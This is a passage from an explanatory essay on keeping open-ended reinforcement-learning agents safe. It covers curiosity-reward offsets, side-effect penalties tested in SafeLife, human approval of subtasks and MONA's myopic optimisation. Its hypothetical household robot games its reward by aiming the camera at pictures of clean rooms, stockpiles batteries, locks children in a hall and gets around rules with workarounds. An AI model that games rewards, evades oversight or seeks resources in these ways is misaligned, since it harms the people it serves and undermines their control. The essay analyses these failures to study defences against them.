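For example, suppose a task has four steps, a discount of 0.9 per step, and a curiosity reward of 1 on each of the first three steps. Those rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at the start. The deduction on the fourth step is about 3.72, which is also worth 2.71 at the start, so the agent gains nothing overall from the curiosity rewards. A more general version cancels each reward with a deduction after a fixed delay.

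The researchers tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The curiosity reward was larger for squares the agent had visited less often. An agent with an ordinary bonus of this kind can gain by procrastinating, for instance by turning left and right on the same square. These are the results for the setting with the largest bonus:

| Bonus added to the task reward | Steps to reach the goal after training | Training steps needed |
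|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | – |
| Ordinary novelty bonus | 62.0 | 6.1 million |
| Paid back at the end | Never learned | – |
| Paid back at the end, average bonus subtracted | 51.2 | 1.3 million |
| Paid back after ten steps, average bonus subtracted | 38.0 | 1.2 million |

Unless the average bonus is subtracted from every reward, the final deduction is very large, and the agent may at first learn that everything near the end of the task, including the goal, is bad.

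Forbes and colleagues describe the delay as useful because it makes it hard for the agent to discover that curiosity brings no extra reward in the long run. Relying on that difficulty is a weakness if the agent plans. Once an OaK agent's model could predict the deduction, its planner would ignore the bonus, and the agent would be no more curious than it was without the bonus. The proof also assumes that the task ends, whereas an OaK agent runs continuously.

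The method's guarantee also doesn't cover most empowerment rewards, which are the main exception and the intrinsic rewards most closely related to control. The guarantee holds only if a reward doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, and empowerment measures what the agent could do later.

### When the guarantee gets in the way

In a long game, deducting an agent's curiosity rewards at the end can stop it from learning. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this method on the game Montezuma's Revenge in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and agents trained this way never scored a point. The deduction has to make up for all the discounting since the start, so it grows exponentially with the length of the game. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a game of 1,000 steps, curiosity rewards worth 10 at the start would require a final deduction of about 229,000.

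The researchers also tried an older method that gradually reduces the curiosity reward to zero. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the curiosity reward approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. In this game, the agent apparently still needed the curiosity reward after it had learned to score.

Their own method doesn't reduce the curiosity reward unless it would change the agent's choice. Suppose a robot's current policy is to tidy, which earns 10 in task reward and none for curiosity. Exploring earns 8 in task reward and 5 for curiosity, so adding the two would favour exploring by 13 to 10. The method cuts the curiosity reward to just under 2, which leaves tidying slightly ahead. If exploring earned 10 or more in task reward, the method wouldn't cut the curiosity reward.

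One version of the method, which phases in these corrections during training, scored significantly higher than ordinary curiosity over 20 runs. It doesn't require the task to end. Its proof doesn't depend on the form of the intrinsic reward, so it could in principle cover empowerment, but the experiments used only curiosity.

The method depends on the agent's estimates of how much task reward each action will bring. A robot that wrongly estimates that studying the washing machine will help it tidy rooms could keep studying it. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy, but an agent that never stops learning may not meet either condition.

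### Putting the task first

Another approach is to let the agent be as curious as it likes, provided that it gives up no task reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, state this as a constraint:

maximise *J*_{E+I}(π) subject to *J*_E(π) = max over π′ of *J*_E(π′)

Among the policies that earn the most total task reward, *J*_E, the agent should choose the one with the highest total of task and intrinsic reward, *J*_{E+I}. Because these policies all earn the same task reward, this is the one that earns the most intrinsic reward for curiosity.

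Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so the researchers train two policies side by side. One pursues only the task reward and serves as the standard. The other pursues

(1 + α)*e* + *i*

where *e* is the task reward, *i* is the intrinsic reward and α is an extra weight on the task. When the curious policy earns less task reward than the standard, α goes up. When it earns more, α goes down.

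The robot that switched to exploring when its designer doubled the weight on novelty illustrates this. Mostly tidying gave it 3.8 in task reward and 0.2 in weighted novelty per minute, a total of 4.0. Mostly exploring gave it 2.5 and 2.0, a total of 4.5. It therefore explores when α = 0, but tidies once α exceeds about 0.38.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with others in 61 Atari games. An agent with ordinary curiosity had an estimated 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on the game score alone, while an agent trained with their method had a probability of 0.65. In most games α rose during training, so the agent explored first and concentrated on the score later. In some games α fell, which could not have happened under a fixed schedule for reducing curiosity.

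*Goal Hijacking* suggests a related constraint, which keeps the agent's policy close to a trusted policy trained without intrinsic rewards. The Atari results are a reason for caution about relying on closeness alone. Chen and colleagues tested a method that kept the curious policy close to the task-only policy without requiring it to earn as much task reward. In the games where curiosity helps most, this method's average score was 1.54 on a scale relative to the task-only agent, compared with 436 for their own method. A few games probably dominate these averages, and the margins of error are wide but don't overlap. If the task-only agent never finds the key, a curious agent that has to stay close to it may not find the key either.

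The constraint compares the agent with the best task policy it has found so far. If that policy and the curiosity-driven policy are both stuck in a poor routine, the agent can satisfy the constraint while neglecting most of the task. The improvement was also less consistent when the researchers used a different curiosity formula.

### Penalties for changing what the agent can do

All of these methods protect the task from the agent's curiosity. Protecting people from the way the agent performs its task requires something that makes harmful means less attractive. Attainable utility preservation does this by penalising actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula as

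*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σ |*Q*_i(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_i(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. There are *N* auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue. *Q*_i(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the agent is penalized for gaining ability to achieve the auxiliary goals as well as for losing it.

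Here is an invented example with two auxiliary goals:

| Action | Task reward | Change for goal 1 | Change for goal 2 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy carefully | 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.97 | 1.9 | −1 |
| Tidy fast and break a lamp | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2.4 | 1 | −57 |
| Stockpile batteries | 3 | +4 | +2 | 2.1 | 0 | −87 |

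The robot breaks the lamp if the penalty is small, tidies carefully if it is medium, and does nothing if it is large.

The method is attractive because nobody has to list everything the robot shouldn't break. Breaking a lamp makes many goals harder to achieve, so the penalty may discourage it even if none of the auxiliary goals involves lamps.

### What happened in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of computer games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, coloured green, do not affect its reward, and the researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, called avoiding side effects a large and unsolved problem and said that attainable utility preservation needed more work before it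 could handle worlds of this size.

The earlier version of the method used many random auxiliary goals in tiny worlds, but Turner and colleagues used only one in SafeLife. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. Raising that number became the auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations before training on the task with the penalty.

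| Task | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent | Task reward compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, a single goal with no obvious meaning was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes the agent less able to achieve most goals, so the damage would show up in its ability to achieve almost any one of them. If so, the method may work less well where harm leaves most of the agent's abilities unchanged.

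The researchers also tried penalising every change from the starting state. This penalty caused fewer side effects than their method on two of the tasks, but where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. A family home is more like the environment with random new cells, since much of it changes without the robot doing anything.

Turner and colleagues tested the agents only on their training levels, usually eight per set. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although the penalised agents still did less damage than the ordinary ones. When the researchers raised the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving, as the robot does in the last column of the earlier table. They also warn that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning. An OaK agent is always learning, so this risk would remain for as long as it runs.

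SafeLife is better evidence about breaking things than about gaining power. The experiment measured damage to green patterns, and the environment had no money or computing power for the agent to hoard. The formula penalises stockpiling, but the experiment didn't show that the penalty prevents it.

### Why a one-off penalty may not be enough

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing from the robot's present situation. Ordering a spare battery adds a penalty because it increases the robot's ability. Once the battery has arrived, the robot would have it even if it did nothing, so keeping it adds no further penalty.

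An agent that maximises average reward will accept that one-off penalty for any lasting gain, so a larger penalty would only increase the time the battery takes to make up for it. The designers of an OaK agent would therefore need a penalty that continues for as long as the agent has the extra ability. To calculate it, the agent would have to estimate what it could do now if it had never placed the order, which becomes harder as time passes.

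The result also depends on the auxiliary goals. Locking the children in the hall makes it easier to keep the flat tidy, so the formula would capture the change if one of the goals were tidiness, but might not if the only goal were watering plants. The formula measures only the robot's abilities, so it doesn't directly count what the children can no longer do.

### Using the values OaK already learns

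An OaK agent would already have most of what this penalty requires. It learns a value function for every subtask, and it could use its model to estimate each value after a particular action and after doing nothing. A designer could treat the subtasks as auxiliary goals. The SafeLife agent spent a million steps learning the values for one goal, while an OaK agent would have values for thousands as a by-product of its ordinary learning. This idea comes from comparing the two designs, and no experiments have tested it.

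The penalty would need at least two changes. In the subtasks that Sutton and colleagues recommend, the value includes the ordinary reward, so if the robot found a better way to tidy, nearly all its subtask values would rise together and it would be penalized for doing its job well. One change would be to subtract the main task's value from each subtask's value, which would remove much of that effect.

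The other change is that the agent would choose the goals. An OaK agent keeps replacing its subtasks, so the penalty would change with them. If the agent discarded all its subtasks about doors, it could lock a door without affecting the penalty. Designers could prevent this by keeping a fixed copy of some older subtasks, including a few they chose themselves, but the agent would then have to keep their values up to date for the penalty, which doesn't help it plan.

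### Capping the bonus

A cap on bonus weights is one of the simplest limits to add, since an option went straight through the grey field only when the bonus was very large.

A fixed cap is hard to choose, because a bonus of 10 is large if the robot's reward is 2 a minute and tiny if it is 2,000. The cap could instead depend on the past values of the feature's weight. Suppose the weight on a door feature has stayed between 0 and 9 on 999 days and jumped to 100 on one day because of a learning error. If the cap is a value that the weight has exceeded on only 1 per cent of days, it is at most 9 despite the error.

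Even if each subtask's bonus is capped, a chord that combines subtasks could still have a large total bonus. If a chord adds up the bonuses of 20 subtasks, each capped at 5, the agent can still be working for a total of 100. The designer would have to cap the sum as well.

The cap on bonuses would matter most if a practice rule could let a subtask control the robot. The planner ignores bonuses, so the robot could still lock the children in the hall even if every bonus were set to 1.

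### Asking people to approve new subtasks

People could also check each subtask before the agent works on it, but the workload would soon become a problem. A robot that has 10,000 subtasks and replaces 1 per cent of them every day would propose 100 new ones a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than eight hours.

Reviewers may not be able to tell what a feature stands for, so seeing what the option does would be more useful. The robot could practise in a simulation and show where each option ends. A program could approve the options that affect only the robot's own position and send reviewers those that move people, spend money or change who can open a door. Reviewers would then check only a small share of the options, but they would depend on the simulation's predictions and the program's criteria for what matters.

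Approving subtasks one at a time can't rule out harmful combinations. A household robot could reasonably learn to open a door, call the children and close a door, but together these skills are enough to lock the children in. A second check before the planner uses a hard-to-undo sequence of options would catch more of these cases.

If reviewers keep rejecting different ways of emptying the kitchen, that is evidence that the reward itself needs changing. Adjustable rewards of the kind Silver and Sutton propose would let people make that change.

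### Tying exploration to a purpose

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes guiding what a robot explores instead of checking each goal it sets. The paper covers robots that learn without a fixed end, collecting skills through curiosity and self-generated goals. Such a robot may learn a great deal that is of no use to its owner. To focus its exploration, the robot is given a purpose, defined as what people want it to accomplish, and holds an internal version of that purpose, called a desire.

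If the family's purpose is a tidy home, for example, the robot would practise opening cupboards and folding clothes before it practised balancing spoons. It would still choose its own goals, but from a narrower range.

The paper is mainly a framework, and it names three problems that designers would have to solve. First, the robot's desire has to match the human purpose. In the flat, the robot might instead end up with a desire for rooms that nobody uses. Second, the purpose has to connect to specific goals in the robot's surroundings, such as clothes in the wardrobe. Otherwise, the robot might count clothes under the bed as tidy. Third, the robot needs a way to decide between conflicting desires, such as when one person wants the kitchen clean and another wants to cook.

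Giving an agent a purpose could make it less dangerous by limiting what it learns to do. A robot that never explores online banking will be bad at moving money. But the skills that help with almost every goal are likely to be relevant to that purpose too. A tidying robot, for example, has good reason to learn about keys, doors and chargers. And if the robot has the wrong desire, focusing its exploration will make it better at pursuing that desire.

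### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

A short planning horizon removes much of an agent's reason to collect resources or prevent a shutdown, but it also makes the agent useless for most long tasks. The method in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to get around this by having an overseer look ahead on the agent's behalf. The agent chooses actions to maximise

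*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

A robot might earn one point per minute for each of four rooms that looks tidy to a camera. If it tidies the rooms, taking ten minutes on each, it earns 140 points in an hour. If it instead spends the first minute pointing the camera at pictures of clean rooms, it earns 4 points a minute for the remaining 59 minutes, or 236 points. An agent that learns from the whole hour's reward will use the pictures if it ever discovers that option.

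Under *MONA*, the robot's only reward for moving the camera is the overseer's approval score. The overseer sees no good reason for the move and gives it −5. Picking up the first toy also earns only approval, but the overseer expects it to help and gives it 3. The robot picks up the toy, even if it has already discovered what the camera trick would earn later, because later reward doesn't count.

The method still allows cheating that raises reward within a single step. The robot would have a reason to cover the camera if doing so raised its reward at once and the overseer didn't notice. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff, arguing that cheating in one step is easier to deal with than a plan spread over many. This is plausible because the bad action and its reward occur together. The paper also argues that the agent has no reason to learn strategies the overseer can't understand, because they earn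 no extra approval.

An agent trained under *MONA* performs worse when its overseer doesn't understand a good plan. AlphaZero gave up pieces for an advantage many moves later, and a weaker player approving each move might have rejected those sacrifices. If an overseer recognises a useful preparatory step nine times out of ten, a plan that needs five such steps has a 59 per cent chance of being approved throughout. The agent can carry out a step better than its overseer could, but it will struggle to discover long plans whose value the overseer can't see.

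Options make it less clear what should count as one myopic step. If the step is a whole option, such as ordering something online, the agent can still earn the full reward for a scheme that fits inside that option. If the step is a single motor command, the overseer has to judge thousands of decisions every hour. OaK is also a poor fit for this method because it relies on a value function that learns about distant rewards from experience, and *MONA* replaces much of that function with the overseer's judgement.

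Designers can give an agent limited foresight. *MONA* treats the share of foresight that comes from optimisation as adjustable. A household robot could plan freely for the next hour and need approval for anything whose benefit comes later. It could then charge its battery without approval but would need approval to buy a second one.

### Control against invention

Several of these limits prevent the agent from doing things nobody expected. Some researchers think this conflicts with the reason for building such agents. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control the creativity of an open-ended system productively and predictably.

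No fixed list of approved goals can be complete for an open-ended agent. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) defines an open-ended process as one that keeps producing things an observer considers new, over an infinite horizon. For the agents the paper studies, those things can include goals. If an observer could list all of an agent's future goals in advance, the agent wouldn't be open-ended by this definition.

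*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that an initially effective constraint may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating it. For example, the family might forbid the robot to lock doors when a lock is the only way it knows to keep people out. A year later, it may have learned to keep them out without breaking the rule, by wedging a chair under the handle or making the kitchen so cold that nobody wants to go in.

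Most useful invention arguably doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals. AlphaZero found ways of playing that surprised experts, although its goal never changed and its only actions were moves in the game. An agent looking for a better battery material can propose compounds that no chemist has thought of, and it doesn't need to choose its own purpose or have access to money to do so. People want new solutions far more often than new goals, and they can usually test a solution before anyone acts on it.

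The reply works well when a simulation or a laboratory can check the result. It works less well for a household robot, which has to try things in the home where it will use them. It also doesn't remove the worry about harmful means, since wedging a chair under a door handle is a new solution to an old problem. AlphaZero is safe because it can affect only a narrow range of things, and a household robot with the same limit would not be much help.

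OaK falls between the two cases. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* describes open-ended systems as having no fixed, explicit objective, but an OaK agent has one, its main reward, and only its subtasks are open-ended. Designers could therefore keep the reward under close control and leave the agent free to invent subtasks, as long as they also limited what it could do with the resulting skills. Sutton argues that nobody can say beforehand which abstractions an agent will need. This is a reason against restricting the subtasks themselves, but it doesn't justify giving the agent access to money, for example.

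Researchers could measure how much freedom an agent would lose under a given limit. They could give the same agent a series of problems, with and without the limit, and count how many it solves and how many of its solutions surprise experts. Such tests would fit the approach in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which strongly favours building open-ended systems. The paper argues that safety work has to proceed alongside the design, because the solutions may depend on how the system works, and it treats solving the safety problems as a minimum specification for any system worth building.
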